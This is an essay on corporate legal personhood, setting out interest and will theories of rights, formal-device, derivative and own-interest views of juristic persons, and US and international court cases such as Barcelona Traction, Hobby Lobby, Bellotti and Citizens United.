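# Corporate rights and whether legal persons without feelings have interests of their own

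## Legal persons, rights and interests

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and lawyers call them natural persons. Companies, universities, charities, foundations and states are legal persons too, known as juristic persons or, to some writers, artificial persons. A juristic person can own a building, borrow money, sue a supplier and lose a lawsuit. It cannot marry, and hardly anyone thinks it can be happy or in pain. The people who work in a company feel things, but the company itself lacks sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

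Roman cities owned property and made contracts in their own names, and medieval church lawyers had to settle the legal status of monasteries because monks could not own anything (Kurki 2023, *Legal Personhood*). Jurists argued intensely about the nature of corporations from the nineteenth century on, then largely lost interest. By 1953, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reported that many thought the controversy dead. It has revived, partly because philosophers have taken up corporations again and partly because scholars and campaigners now debate legal personhood for animals, rivers and AI systems. If a company can hold rights without feeling anything, the questions are what entitles it to those rights and whether the same justification would apply to anything else.

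### Members, property and debts

Most juristic persons have members, the people who belong to them or own a share in them. The members of a company are its shareholders. If three friends buy a van together, each of them owns part of it, but if they form a company that buys the van, the company owns it and the friends own shares in the company. The International Court of Justice (1970) held that a shareholder has no right to the company's assets while the company exists. Shareholders have separate rights to a dividend once the company has declared one, to attend and vote at general meetings, and to a portion of whatever remains when the company winds up.

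The separation also protects the members. Under limited liability, the company's creditors can pursue its assets but ordinarily cannot touch the members' houses and savings, so shareholders risk only what they put in. Courts sometimes make an exception and set the separation aside, for instance when somebody has used a company to commit fraud or dodge a legal obligation. Lawyers call this lifting the corporate veil.

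A juristic person need not contain a group. Kurki imagines a vet, Mary, who sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to keep the money and debts of her practice apart from her own. She can now sign contracts through either of two "legal masks", though she is the only human being involved. Kurki concludes that "corporation" sometimes means a bundle of rights and duties, like Mary Inc., and sometimes an organised group of people to which the law has given a status. One can at least argue that a firm with fifty thousand employees and a century of history has purposes of its own, but this is much harder to argue about a newly registered Mary Inc.

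### Two theories of what a right is

Most of the rights at issue here are claims, which are rights paired with someone else's duty. If Maria owes Ali money, she has a duty to pay him and he has a right that she pay. Philosophers have disagreed for a few hundred years about what it is to have such a right.

Interest theorists hold that a right protects some aspect of its holder's interests by placing others under a duty. Ali has a right because getting the money is normally good for him. In Joseph Raz's formulation, the most widely cited, a being has a right when it can have rights at all and some part of its well-being is reason enough, if nothing else outweighs it, to put somebody else under a duty. The theory easily accounts for infants, who cannot enforce anything but plainly have interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* describes cases that fit it less well. You may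 have a strong interest in the lottery paying your spouse's winning ticket, yet you have no right that it pay. A journalist has a right to protect sources, but the journalist's own interest looks too slight to justify it, and Raz himself rests that right on the public's interest in independent media. Companies raise a further difficulty, because Raz's formulation requires a well-being and it is unclear that a company has one. The formulation also leaves open which beings can have rights at all. Raz excludes even animals, on the ground that they are not of ultimate value.

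Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over another's duty, to enforce or waive it. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a right because he can insist on payment or release her from the debt. Hart called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". The theory captures the link between rights and authority, but it denies rights to infants, animals and people in comas, and it excludes rights that nobody can waive, such as the right not to be enslaved. Companies can meet its test, because a board of directors can demand payment of a debt or forgive it. This requires a decision procedure but no feelings. Adina Preda, who holds a version of the theory, accepts rights for organised groups with collective decision procedures and rejects them for ethnic or linguistic groups that have none, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*. One can still ask whether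 the choice belongs to the company or to the directors who made it. A will theorist who attributes the choice to the company can grant the company rights without deciding whether anything is good or bad for it.

Both theories apply to legal rights, which come from the law of some society, and to moral rights, which rest on moral reasons whether or not any law recognises them. A company has legal rights if the legal system gives it rights. Whether it also has moral rights is contested, and many philosophers reject the idea outright. A moral right can also depend on a legal one. You have no moral claim to a particular van until the law makes it yours, but once it does, a thief who takes it wrongs you morally as well as legally. Perhaps the same holds when a company owns the van, in which case some of its moral rights would depend on law. Such rights could not support a complaint that the law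 itself treats groups unjustly, because that complaint needs a right that exists before the law grants it.

### Three senses of "interest"

The word "interest" causes at least as much trouble as "right", because people use it in three senses and switch between them. It can mean what an entity aims at, as when a firm has an interest in entering the Brazilian market. It can mean what is good for it, as when a child has an interest in a decent diet. It can also mean a financial stake, as when a bank has an interest in a borrower's business.

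An interest can be a financial stake, something that is good for its holder, or an aim. People's aims can differ from what is good for them. A smoker aims at the next cigarette, which is bad for him, and an infant's health is good for her although she does not aim at it. A company can have financial stakes, such as shares in other companies. It is also fairly natural to credit it with aims, written into its constitution or implicit in what its managers pursue year after year. Whether anything can be good or bad for the company itself is disputed. Kurki means interests in this sense when arguing that treating something as a legal person presupposes at least ascribing interests to it.

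The *Group Rights* entry gives the example of a football club whose stated aim is to win matches. Whatever promotes that aim, such as fielding the strongest team, is then in the club's interest, even when it means dropping a member who badly wants to play. So the club seems to have an interest that its members share only because they are members. This reasoning moves from the club's aim to something that sounds like a good for the club, and the case for the club having interests of its own depends largely on whether that step is sound.

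### The seized factory

Three people each hold a third of the shares in a company that makes roof tiles. The government seizes the company's factory without compensation, and the shares lose nearly all their value. Whom has the government wronged?

On the formal-device view, the government infringed the company's legal right because the law had assigned the factory to the company, and no deeper explanation is needed. Legal personhood, on this view, is a technique for assigning rights and duties, and it does not require the holder to have interests. Hans Kelsen even identified the legal person with the rights and duties themselves. Whether the seizure was unjust is a moral question, which the company's legal status does not answer.

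On the derivative view, a juristic person holds rights only on behalf of the human beings behind it. The company's title to the factory was therefore a convenient way of holding something for its three shareholders, and the wrong that matters is the one done to them.

Supporters of the own-interest view think that a legal person has interests that cannot be reduced to those of any human beings, and that it can hold rights because of them. On this view, the company was wronged too, because losing its means of making tiles is a setback separate from the shareholders' loss of money.

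A small change to the story shows that the last two answers differ in substance. Suppose the government pays each shareholder the full former value of the shares but leaves the company with no factory and no money. The staff find equally good jobs, and the company had no debts. A defender of the derivative view would then have little to object to. On the own-interest view, the company still has a grievance because nobody has compensated it. On the formal-device view, the answer depends on what the statute provides.

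Belgium argued a version of the derivative answer before the International Court of Justice in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited (Belgium v. Spain)* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a Canadian company with Belgian shareholders. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain for the shareholders' losses, arguing that a company is merely a means to its shareholders' economic ends and that they are the reality behind it. The court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. The judges reasoned that a single act can damage the interests of many parties while infringing the rights of only one. For example, someone who ruins a debtor also harms the debtor's creditors, but they cannot sue him for it. The rights at issue belonged to the company, which still existed, although it was in receivership. The shareholders could have had an independent claim only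 if the company had ceased to exist in law.

The ruling is clear about who may sue, but it does little to settle which of the three views is right. The judges took their rules from what national legal systems generally provide, which suits the formal-device view. They justified the rule that only the company may sue by saying that a company which serves its own best interests will also serve its shareholders', which leans towards the derivative view. But they also wrote that the company's interests and the shareholders' are separate and can diverge, which strongly supports the own-interest view. They did not need to decide whether a company has interests beyond its legal and financial position.

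Philosophers who write about groups draw a similar line by asking whether a group's right is "its" right or "their" right. Those who say "their" need not reduce the right to a collection of individual rights. For example, one pedestrian's interest in safe walkways may be too slight to oblige a city with dangerous traffic to build them, while the shared interest of all its pedestrians is enough. The pedestrians then hold together a right that none of them holds alone. *Group rights and shared interests* argues that this middle position is unstable, because grounding a true group right requires a collective interest that does not reduce to the members' interests, and positing such an interest already treats the group as a right-holder itself. Raz and others who favour shared rights would deny this. A defender of the derivative view has reason to hope they are correct, because that view must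 explain a juristic person's rights entirely by what matters to people.

Some legal persons are memberless entities, with no shareholders or other owners. For example, a woman might die and leave her fortune to a foundation whose board must spend it on keeping an old lighthouse in repair. If the government seizes the lighthouse, the formal-device theorist and the supporter of the own-interest view give the same answers as they would for a company. The defender of the derivative view has to find a person whose interests the foundation's rights protect. The founder is dead, and the board members have lost nothing that belonged to them. Visitors who loved the lighthouse have lost something, but they had no right to it. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, Dewey (1926) noticed the same gap in charitable foundations generally, since the interests they protect are those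 of the recipients, "who have no rights in the matter".

Defenders of the derivative view could count a foundation's beneficiaries, its late founder or the public at large among "the human beings behind" it. But the more broadly they define that group, the weaker the idea becomes that the entity holds its rights for particular people. They could instead concede that a foundation's rights are only a legal device. They rarely have to choose between these positions for an ordinary company, because whatever protects the company usually protects its shareholders too. They do have to choose for entities without members, and will have to for a company that software runs for no one.

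Lawyers had an earlier version of this dispute in other terms. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent IV taught that a cathedral chapter was a fictional person without a body or will, so nobody could excommunicate it and the penalty had to fall on its members individually. Six centuries later, the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny gave this fiction theory its classic modern form. He held that only human beings have the inner freedom that makes a person, and that the law treats a non-person as a person when it calls a corporation one. Otto von Gierke opposed him with the real-entity theory, on which an organised group is a living thing with a will of its own, which the law recognises but does not create. These theories match the three views only loosely. Savigny and Gierke both assumed that a real person must have some inner quality and disagreed about whether groups have it, whereas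 the formal-device view drops the requirement. Gierke was also arguing that groups exist and have wills, which does not by itself show that things can go well or badly for them. Dewey doubted that either theory had fixed practical consequences. He observed that some people had insisted on the real personality of groups to make them pay damages, as with trade unions, and others to strengthen them against outside control.

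## Legal personhood as a formal device

Dewey proposed abandoning the search for the inner quality that Savigny and Gierke had disagreed about. In law, Dewey argued, "person" means whatever the law makes it mean, and a legal person is simply what the historian F. W. Maitland had called a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". Calling a company a person then says only that it has the rights and duties that courts find it to have. It does not imply that the company has the other qualities of a person, just as calling a wine dry does not imply that it is a solid. Common-law judges who called an illegitimate child *filius nullius*, nobody's son, knew that the child had a father. They meant that he lacked the rights of a son born in wedlock. Maitland had noticed that a corporation cannot marry, but that many legal statements about x and y hold whether the letters stand for two men, two corporations or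 one of each.

One worry about treating legal personhood as a formal device is that anything could then qualify, including tables and trees. Dewey answered by defining a legal subject through its effects. Some bodies, human or corporate, act differently depending on their rights and duties. For example, a haulage company that becomes liable for its drivers' accidents will probably train them better. Trees and molecules behave the same whatever a legislature declares about them. The test is sensible for entities that have to follow rules, but it fits babies badly, since a newborn's behaviour doesn't change either. Perhaps changes in the behaviour of the adults around the baby should count, but then so should changes in how loggers treat a tree that has acquired rights.

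Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, took the separation between law and nature further. In a passage that Kurki quotes, he treats "man" as a concept of biology and "person" as a concept of jurisprudence. Most lawyers would accept this distinction, but Kelsen thought they had missed its implication that even a natural person is not the flesh-and-blood human being. In his view, the natural person called White is a bundle of norms, the rights and duties that lawyers attribute to a certain human being, and the company Smith and Co is another. The company's duties also concern what human beings do, since only they can hand over money or deliver goods, and its internal rules determine which human beings must do so.

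On Kelsen's account, people and companies are persons in the same sense, because the law constructs the personhood of both. This broke with the tradition in which Savigny wrote. *Traditions, Myths, and Utopias of Personhood* (Selkälä and Rajavuori, 2017) traces how Immanuel Kant tied being a person to the capacity for moral action, and how Savigny then reserved legal capacity for human beings. History gives Kelsen some support, since legal systems have denied slaves most of the standing of persons even though slaves were human.

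Kelsen's version has an awkward result. If the person is the bundle of rights and duties, nothing separate from the bundle holds it, and "White has a right" means that a right belongs to the bundle labelled "White". A milder version treats the legal person as a point of imputation, like a postal address, to which the law assigns rights and duties. In *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, Gindis defends this idea as a basis for understanding business firms and warns against attributing human qualities to the legal person.

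### How a company comes to owe ten pounds

H. L. A. Hart gave the formal-device view a useful method in *Definition and Theory in Jurisprudence*, his 1953 inaugural lecture at Oxford. Its major theme, according to deepwrite's *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)*, was a criticism of jurists' preoccupation with definitions. Hart thought that the question "What is a company?" misleads people into looking for a thing that the word names, such as an invisible organism, a fiction or a group of shareholders. He suggested asking instead under what conditions a statement about a company is true.

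H. L. A. Hart compared the word "corporation" to the word "trick" in card games. We explain "trick" by describing the rules of certain games rather than by pointing to an object. Each player puts down a card, the highest card wins the round, and the winner has then "taken a trick". Someone who understands this knows what a trick is, and it would be odd to go on to ask what it is made of.

Take the sentence "Smith and Co owes White ten pounds". It can come out true as follows.

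1. A legal system is in force, and one of its rules lets people form a company by filing documents with a registrar. Two sisters named Smith filed the documents, and the registrar issued a certificate for Smith and Co. Where other rules speak of a "buyer" or a "debtor", lawyers may now put in the company's name.
2. Another rule determines whose acts count as the company's. An employee binds the company when she acts within the authority that its directors gave her. The office manager has such authority, and she orders ten pounds' worth of envelopes from White in the company's name.
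3. Under the law of contract, a buyer who has received the goods must pay the agreed price. White delivered the envelopes.
4. Nothing has ended the obligation. Nobody has paid White, he has not let the company off, and the time limit for suing has not run out.
5. So Smith and Co owes White ten pounds.

The steps refer to documents, envelopes, rules and the conduct of several people. Some of those people have relevant states of mind: the manager meant to place an order, and White meant to sell. None of the steps refers to a mind belonging to the company, or to anything that is good or bad for it. The sentence would still be true if the envelopes were useless and the sisters intended to close the company next week. The same rules can also give the company a right. If White had bought the envelopes from Smith and Co, the company would have a right to ten pounds, which its directors could enforce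 or waive.

The sentence is not shorthand for a statement about the sisters, because neither of them owes White anything. Nor does anyone have to pretend that the company is a human being. Hart argued that lawyers use such a sentence to draw a conclusion from rules and facts, and that the conclusion does not itself describe some further object. Other theorists disputed his treatment of legal concepts. Kelly, in *Legal Concepts, Logical Functions and Statements of Fact*, granted that parts of it were open to question but held that some of the criticism was clearly misdirected.

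The five steps prove that a company can have a debt or a right without having interests, but they leave open whether companies do have interests. White's name goes into the same rules in the same way, and White certainly has interests. Someone who holds the own-interest view can therefore accept every step and still maintain that the company, like White, has interests of its own.

### What a company knows

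Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, and Hart's method may seem unable to handle them. For a while, English judges tried to locate the company's mind. *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law* (Walker, 2015), a lecture by a senior British judge, traces these attempts from a 1915 shipping case. A ship ran aground after its badly maintained engines failed, and its owners could escape liability for the lost cargo only if the loss had happened without the company's "actual fault". Viscount Haldane looked for the person who was the company's "directing mind and will". In 1957 Lord Denning went further and compared a company to a human body, with managers as its brain and ordinary workers as its hands.

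Later judges rejected the comparison. In the *Meridian* case of 1995, Lord Hoffmann explained that the shipping company seemed to have only owned ships, so the person who ran the business was also responsible for the engines. This coincidence made Haldane seem to offer "a general metaphysic of companies". In a large firm with many activities, no single person will fit the description for every purpose.

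A prosecution of the supermarket company Tesco, decided in 1993, shows how courts can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's. A shop had sold an 18-rated video to a boy of fourteen. The company had a defence if it neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to believe that he was under age. The judges upheld the conviction, holding that the knowledge that mattered was that of the young woman at the till who made the sale, though nobody supposed that she was Tesco's directing mind. The statute would have achieved little if the company could have relied on the ignorance of directors who had never seen the boy. For a different offence, the purpose of the rule might lead a court to consider a director's knowledge instead. Walker would replace the term "directing mind" with "the relevant responsible director or employee".

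"Tesco knew" works much as "Smith and Co owes" does, with an extra rule for choosing whose knowledge counts as the company's. This fits the formal-device view well. But the rule always depends on a human mind, and there would have been no knowledge to select if no human being had dealt with the customer. A company needs no mind of its own as long as there are people whose states of mind the law can attribute to it.

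### Legalists and the Cheshire cat

Lawyers have never agreed to think about persons in this way. In *Who are Law's Persons? From Cheshire Cats to Responsible Subjects*, Naffine (2003) found jurists deeply divided. Some think the law's person should resemble a person in the philosophical sense, defined by human nature, a soul or the capacity for reason. Others regard the legal person as an abstraction that lawyers find convenient. Naffine later called the first camp realists and the second legalists. (Realists in this sense need not accept Gierke's real-entity theory of groups.) The Cheshire cat of her title is the legalists' person, which consists only of rights and duties. Bryant Smith, an American, had written in 1928 that legal personality apart from legal relations is no more than the cat's smile after the cat has gone.

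Naffine points out that companies are both persons and property: they do business as persons and can themselves be bought and sold. This lends some support to the legalists. Slavery is abhorrent because human beings matter for their own sake, yet few people think that a buyer who takes over Smith and Co wrongs the company. A supporter of the own-interest view can reply that a takeover transfers the shares, while the company keeps its factory, contracts and staff. The sale may therefore leave the company's interests untouched or even advance them.

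Legalists see no natural limit on what can be a legal person. The jurist John Salmond wrote that the law could attribute personality "to a purely imaginary being". COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, takes a similar view. A rock, a cat or a self-driving car is not a legal subject until positive law, the law that people have laid down, makes it one, and a legislature may choose to do so.

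### Whether anything can be a legal person

Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, rejects the "anything goes" approach that Salmond and many others take for granted. Kurki finds two arguments for it and thinks both fail.

The argument from authority is that legislatures and courts decide who has legal rights, so whatever they declare to be a legal person is one. Michael Hartney holds that if a statute says that trees have rights, then trees have legal rights, whether or not this makes moral sense. Kurki replies that a lawyer interprets the statute to find out who must do what, while a theorist explains the resulting rules in the best terms available and need not adopt the legislature's vocabulary. Suppose a parliament declared that ownership is a bundle of rights rather than dominion over an object. Judges would have to take account of the declaration, but a philosopher of property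 could reasonably think that parliament had missed something.

Kurki gives the example of a country whose corrupt elite set up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster, claim that it is a god entitled to public money, and appoint themselves its spokesmen. The country's judges may have to reason as though the monster existed. But an outsider describing the legal system has no reason to list the monster among its members, because the elite have merely created a way to pay themselves. The law has often used less absurd devices of the same sort. American maritime law let claimants sue a ship when its owner lived across the Atlantic, and Justice Holmes described ships as "treated as if endowed with personality".

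Kurki draws on Kelsen for support. Under the German Commercial Code, a buyer who fails to return goods in time counts as having accepted them. Kelsen saw this as a short way for legislators to give two different cases the same consequences, with no pretence involved. Kurki argues that a legislature can likewise attach to a river the consequences that normally attach to a person without making the river a person.

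The argument from corporations is that if something as invisible and intangible as a company can be a legal person, surely a river can too. Kurki thinks this argument relies on a double meaning of "corporation", which the one-woman firm Mary Inc. illustrates. If companies are only bundles of rights and duties, which Kurki calls legal platforms, their example is irrelevant to rivers, because asking whether a river could be such a bundle would be like asking whether a river could be a debt. If companies are organised groups, the example shows only that human groups can be legal persons. That is unsurprising, since such groups can act and arguably have interests, and it gives little support to the claim that rivers can be legal persons.

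These replies rest on Kurki's view that a right corresponds to a duty owed to somebody, and that breaking the duty wrongs them. A guardian who squanders a baby's savings wrongs the baby. A gardener who neglects a plant he has agreed to water may wrong its owner, but not the plant. Kurki holds that only sentient beings have the kind of stake that makes it possible to wrong them, but allows an exception for groups because they consist of sentient beings. Some entities are clearly excluded. Kurki asks, for example, what it could mean to confer legal personhood on one particular sip of coffee, taken at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022.

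Legalists can give up the example of the sip of coffee, since rules about it would have no application, and Salmond's "purely imaginary being" was rhetorical anyway. Their best reply is that if the law treats something in every respect as a person, there is no further question of whether it is "really" a legal person. People accept parcels with or without a commercial code, so the German rule departs from a fact that exists independently of law. But legal personhood, like a tax debt, exists only because of law. If the law treats you in every respect as owing a hundred pounds in tax, you owe it, and nobody would add that you do not really owe it. If a river's guardians can hold money, make contracts and sue polluters in its name, and courts enforce all this, a legalist will ask what more the river needs to be a legal person. Kurki accepts that such arrangements are valid law with legal consequences,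 so the two sides could agree about every rule and still disagree over whether to call the river a legal person.

Kurki can answer that something is missing, because nobody has shown that the duties are owed to the river rather than to the people and animals that depend on it. Legalists will reply that a duty is owed to the party in whose name the claim is brought and to whom the damages are paid. The dispute is therefore about whether only something that can be wronged can hold a legal right. An interest theorist has good grounds for thinking so, but courts can decide cases without settling the question. Kurki also suggests that some river arrangements may be best understood as foundations or trusts, "not really representing anyone at all", with administrators who simply carry out a purpose. By that reasoning, it may be that no one holds the rights of the foundation that maintains the lighthouse,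 which is a difficulty for Kurki because lawyers routinely count foundations as legal persons.

The legalists seem to me to explain better what lawyers mean by legal personhood. But Kurki is right that if legal personhood is as thin as the legalists hold, companies' having it is no evidence that they, or anything else, can be wronged. This point matters more for the argument from companies to other entities.

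### Which rights, and for what reason

On the formal view, we learn very little about how the law treats somebody from the fact that she is a legal person. Kurki imagines Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may legally hit or kill. She is still a legal person if all that matters is the capacity to have rights and duties.

The history of women's legal status supplies less fanciful examples. Naffine's *Policing the Legal Person* discusses the Persons Cases, in which judges, most of them in England, had to decide between the 1860s and the 1920s whether women counted as "persons" under statutes about voting, public office and the professions. Gwyneth Bebb, who had earned top marks in law at Oxford, applied to sit the solicitors' preliminary examinations. The Solicitors Act of 1843 referred to any "person", but in 1914 the Court of Appeal held that women were not persons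 for the purposes of the Act because they had never been attorneys. In 1929 the Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, took the opposite approach. Lord Sankey answered those who asked why the word should include women with "why should it not", and the court held that women were persons who could sit in the Canadian Senate.

A formalist can accurately record that women could not become solicitors under the first decision and could become senators under the second, but the idea of a right-and-duty-bearing unit favours neither outcome. Lord Sankey's answer assumes that excluding women needs a justification, which is a judgment about women and public office. The new status also did not settle which other rights women would have. Naffine notes that English law treated a wife's refusal of sex with her husband as legally irrelevant until the 1990s.

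Dewey would not have regarded this gap as a defect. He wanted courts to settle disputes on the facts, without relying on the concept of personality, by looking at the consequences of giving a particular right or duty to a particular kind of body. This advice is sound but incomplete, because judges who follow it still have to know whose good the consequences are supposed to serve, and they cannot learn that from the concept of a legal person.

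The same five steps that give Smith and Co its debt could give it almost any right. Parliament could enact that every registered company has a vote in general elections and that its directors decide how to cast it. The sentence "Smith and Co has a vote" would then be true in the same way as the sentence about the ten pounds. Most people would think the debt sensible and the vote outrageous. They might say that the vote would give the Smith sisters a second voice, or that a company has no stake of its own in who governs. Both reasons go beyond the formal-device view, since the first is about the people behind the company and the second is about the company itself.

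## Rights held on behalf of members: the United States

American judges usually justify giving a company a constitutional right by pointing to the people who use the company. The US Constitution does not mention corporations, so the Supreme Court has had to decide, clause by clause, which protections a company can claim. Blair and Pollman (2015) reviewed two centuries of these decisions in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*. They concluded that the court had taken the derivative view, protecting corporations only as a way of protecting human beings and never as persons in their own right.

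*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014) states this reasoning most plainly. Hobby Lobby is a chain of arts-and-crafts shops with more than 13,000 employees, and five members of a Christian family control its stock. Federal rules required its health plan to cover contraceptives, including some that the family equated with abortion. The company asked for an exemption under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which protects "a person's exercise of religion". Justice Alito, writing for the majority, called a corporation "simply a form of organization used by human beings to achieve desired ends". He reasoned that the law gives corporations rights in order to protect those human beings. Applying the rule against unreasonable searches to a company protects its employees' privacy, and applying the rule against taking property without compensation protects everyone with a financial stake in the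 company. In the same way, giving Hobby Lobby religious freedom protects the religious freedom of the people who own and control it. The company won its exemption through an argument that did not depend on the company having religious beliefs of its own.

American judges have long based corporations' rights on the rights of their members. In 1809 the Bank of the United States sued two citizens of Georgia in a federal court, which could hear the case only if the parties were citizens of different states. Chief Justice Marshall held that the bank, a "mere legal entity", was not a citizen, but that the court could consider the citizenship of its members, who all came from Pennsylvania. In the 1880s railway companies complained that California taxed them unequally. Justice Field, hearing the case in a lower court, answered that people do not lose their right to equal protection by uniting in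 a corporation. Pollman (2015), in *Reconceiving Corporate Personhood*, finds that the doctrine began with the limited aim of protecting individuals' property and contracts, and that the Supreme Court later expanded it without a coherent explanation.

Looking through a company to its members caused problems early on. In an 1844 case, the shareholders of a railway company included a bank and an insurance company, some of whose own shareholders came from the same state as the man suing the railway. If the judges had counted those shareholders, the federal courts would have had no jurisdiction. Ten years later the court settled on a presumption that all of a company's shareholders are citizens of the state that incorporated it. The members were still the official reason for the rule, but nobody checked who they were. The presumption was often false, and in 1856 the judges themselves allowed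 a shareholder to sue his own bank as a citizen of a different state.

Chief Justice Taney raised a different worry in 1839. A Georgia bank claimed that it could do business in Alabama because its members, as American citizens, could. Taney replied that if members claimed a citizen's privileges through their company, they would also have to accept a citizen's liabilities, which meant paying the company's debts. The same complaint applies to Hobby Lobby, whose owners are not liable for its debts but can obtain a religious exemption for it on the basis of their own faith. The owners could fairly answer that legislatures grant limited liability to encourage investment and have never asked investors to give up their religion in return.

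### Rights that companies do not have

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the court protected companies against unreasonable searches but refused them the privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to be forced to give evidence against oneself. It protected them against searches because a company is "after all, but an association of individuals". When it came to self-incrimination, however, the judges treated the company as separate from those individuals. They reasoned that the privilege covers only witnesses who would incriminate themselves, so an employee cannot use it to withhold documents that incriminate the company. They added that a state that charters a corporation must be able to inspect its books. Blair and Pollman point out that this is just as much a reason to deny companies protection from searches.

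Blair and Pollman explain such refusals by asking what people would lose. An employee keeps his own privilege whether or not his employer has one, and the Smith sisters can vote whether or not their company can.

*Braswell v. United States* (1988) is harder to explain in this way. Randy Braswell had run his business as a sole proprietor before moving it into companies that he alone owned. When a grand jury demanded the companies' records, he objected that handing them over would help to convict him. The court ruled by five votes to four that he had to produce them because he held them as the companies' representative, but that prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had personally done so. Like the vet's firm Mary Inc., these companies had only one person behind them, and the privilege at stake was his own. A judge who simply looked through the company would have let him refuse, but the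 majority was concerned that this would make business crime harder to investigate. The interests of the people behind a company can show why it might deserve a right, but judges also weigh the harm that the right could do to others.

Rusch notes in *Freedom of Information and Privacy* that the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) on the wording of a statute, not on the Constitution. The Freedom of Information Act exempts law-enforcement records from disclosure when their release would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy". AT&T argued that the Act defines "person" to include corporations, so corporations must have personal privacy. All eight justices who took part disagreed. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules corporations lack 'personal privacy'* (2011) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's observation that nobody speaks of a corporation's personal characteristics or personal tragedies.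 Roberts added that corporations might well have tragedies, but that we don't use the word "personal" for them. The decision therefore leaves open whether exposure can harm a company itself. Three years later, a legal definition of "person" that included corporations did help Hobby Lobby, but that company could also point to a family whose beliefs were at stake.

### Speech for the sake of listeners

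The court also protects companies for the sake of people outside them. In 1976 it struck down a Virginia ban on advertising the prices of medicines. Consumers had brought the case, and the judges relied on their interest in knowing the prices. Blair and Pollman call such a right instrumental, since the law gives it to the speaker to protect somebody else.

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to politics. Two banks and three other companies, including Gillette, wanted to spend money opposing a Massachusetts ballot proposal for a graduated income tax on individuals. State law made such spending a crime unless the ballot question materially affected the company's business, and it declared that questions solely about taxing individuals never did. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the law, reasoning that a company's freedom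 of speech comes from the protection of its property and therefore covers only issues that affect its property.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, reasoned that the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on who is speaking. In his view, a debate about taxation is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects, and an argument may be just as useful to voters when a bank pays to publish it. He wrote that the government may not limit "the stock of information from which members of the public may draw". In 1980 the Court quoted *Bellotti* when it allowed utility companies in New York to enclose leaflets on controversial issues with their bills.

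This rationale is easier for a company to meet than the derivative one, because the company needs neither opinions nor members who share them. The resulting right is weaker, however, because if it exists for the audience, the government may regulate speech for the audience's benefit. Blair and Pollman give the example of Littleton Neighbors Voting No, a group funded only by Wal-Mart, which spent $170,000 to defeat a zoning restriction in Colorado that would have kept out a new Wal-Mart store. Voters needed to know who funded the group to judge its advertisements properly, so a listener-based right is compatible with a duty to disclose who is paying.

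Blair and Pollman go further and doubt that the public gains much from hearing Coca-Cola's views on same-sex marriage, since the company has no special knowledge of the subject. They think the government should not need a compelling reason to regulate such speech. But judges would then have to decide which speakers know enough to be worth hearing, which the *Bellotti* majority had good reason to avoid.

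*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) combined both rationales. Citizens United was a non-profit corporation that had made a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate. Federal law, enforced by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts near an election out of their general funds. The *Bellotti* majority had noted in a footnote that its decision implied no comparable right in elections for public office. In 2010 the court recognized such a right for all corporations, including business companies. It repeated that the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation, which is an argument about listeners. But it also called corporations "associations of citizens", which suggests that they speak for their members.

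Justice Stevens, who had joined the *Bellotti* majority, dissented. He wrote that corporations help people to act and that their personhood is often a useful legal fiction, but that they are not members of "We the People". When a company runs an advertisement endorsing a candidate, he argued, the speakers are presumably not its customers or employees, and its shareholders are usually far removed from the decision. The directors have the best claim to be the speakers, but they generally may not spend the company's money on their own purposes. Stevens concluded that if the law stops such advertisements, "no one's autonomy, dignity, or political equality has been impinged upon". His objection accepts the derivative view but holds that the majority misapplied it.

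### Finding the people behind the company

Blair and Pollman turn Stevens's question into a test. Before giving a company a right on its members' behalf, judges should be able to identify a fairly stable group of people whom the company represents, and those people should have joined together for a purpose related to the right. German courts ask a similar question when they apply the penetration doctrine under Article 19(3) of the Basic Law.

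Citizens United itself passes the test because its supporters had joined together to engage in political advocacy. Coca-Cola, which has hundreds of thousands of constantly changing shareholders, many of them other companies, does not. Even a complete list of its shareholders at a given moment would not show that they had come together to express a political opinion. Justice White had made the same point in his *Bellotti* dissent, writing that investors may share a wish to make money, but they no longer share a purpose when their company campaigns on questions unconnected with its business.

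The turnover of shareholders matters much less for property rights. If the government seizes a Coca-Cola bottling plant, whoever holds the shares that day loses money, and this is clear without knowing their names or religions. Blair and Pollman suggest that the property rights of large public companies may now rest on instrumental grounds, such as the usefulness of companies and the integrity of financial markets. The derivative view does not seem to need this concession, because shareholders have a common financial interest even if they have nothing else in common.

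Even with a closely held company, it is unclear whose rights should count. Justice Alito first listed shareholders, officers and employees among the people whom a company's rights protect, but on religion he considered only those who own and control the company. Justice Ginsburg objected in dissent that the exemption would affect thousands of employees and their dependants who did not share the owners' faith. Blair and Pollman would decide separately for each right which people count, and would be more cautious where those people's interests conflict.

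The derivative view can also justify restrictions. In 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress to ban corporate political contributions, arguing that directors should not use "stockholders' money" this way, and Congress passed a ban two years later. The majority in *Bellotti* rejected a similar argument from Massachusetts, which had said that its law protected shareholders who disagreed with the managers. The judges thought that the law was poorly suited to this aim and that shareholders could settle such matters through the company's own voting procedures. These procedures offer very little to someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund.

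### Whether members can lend a company their voice

In *Why Moral Rights of Free Speech for Business Corporations Cannot Be Justified*, Wright argues that shareholders might be unable to give a company their freedom of speech even if they can be identified, because of the kind of right free speech is. The argument covers only moral rights and business companies. Wright argues separately that companies lack the interests they would need to hold such a right themselves.

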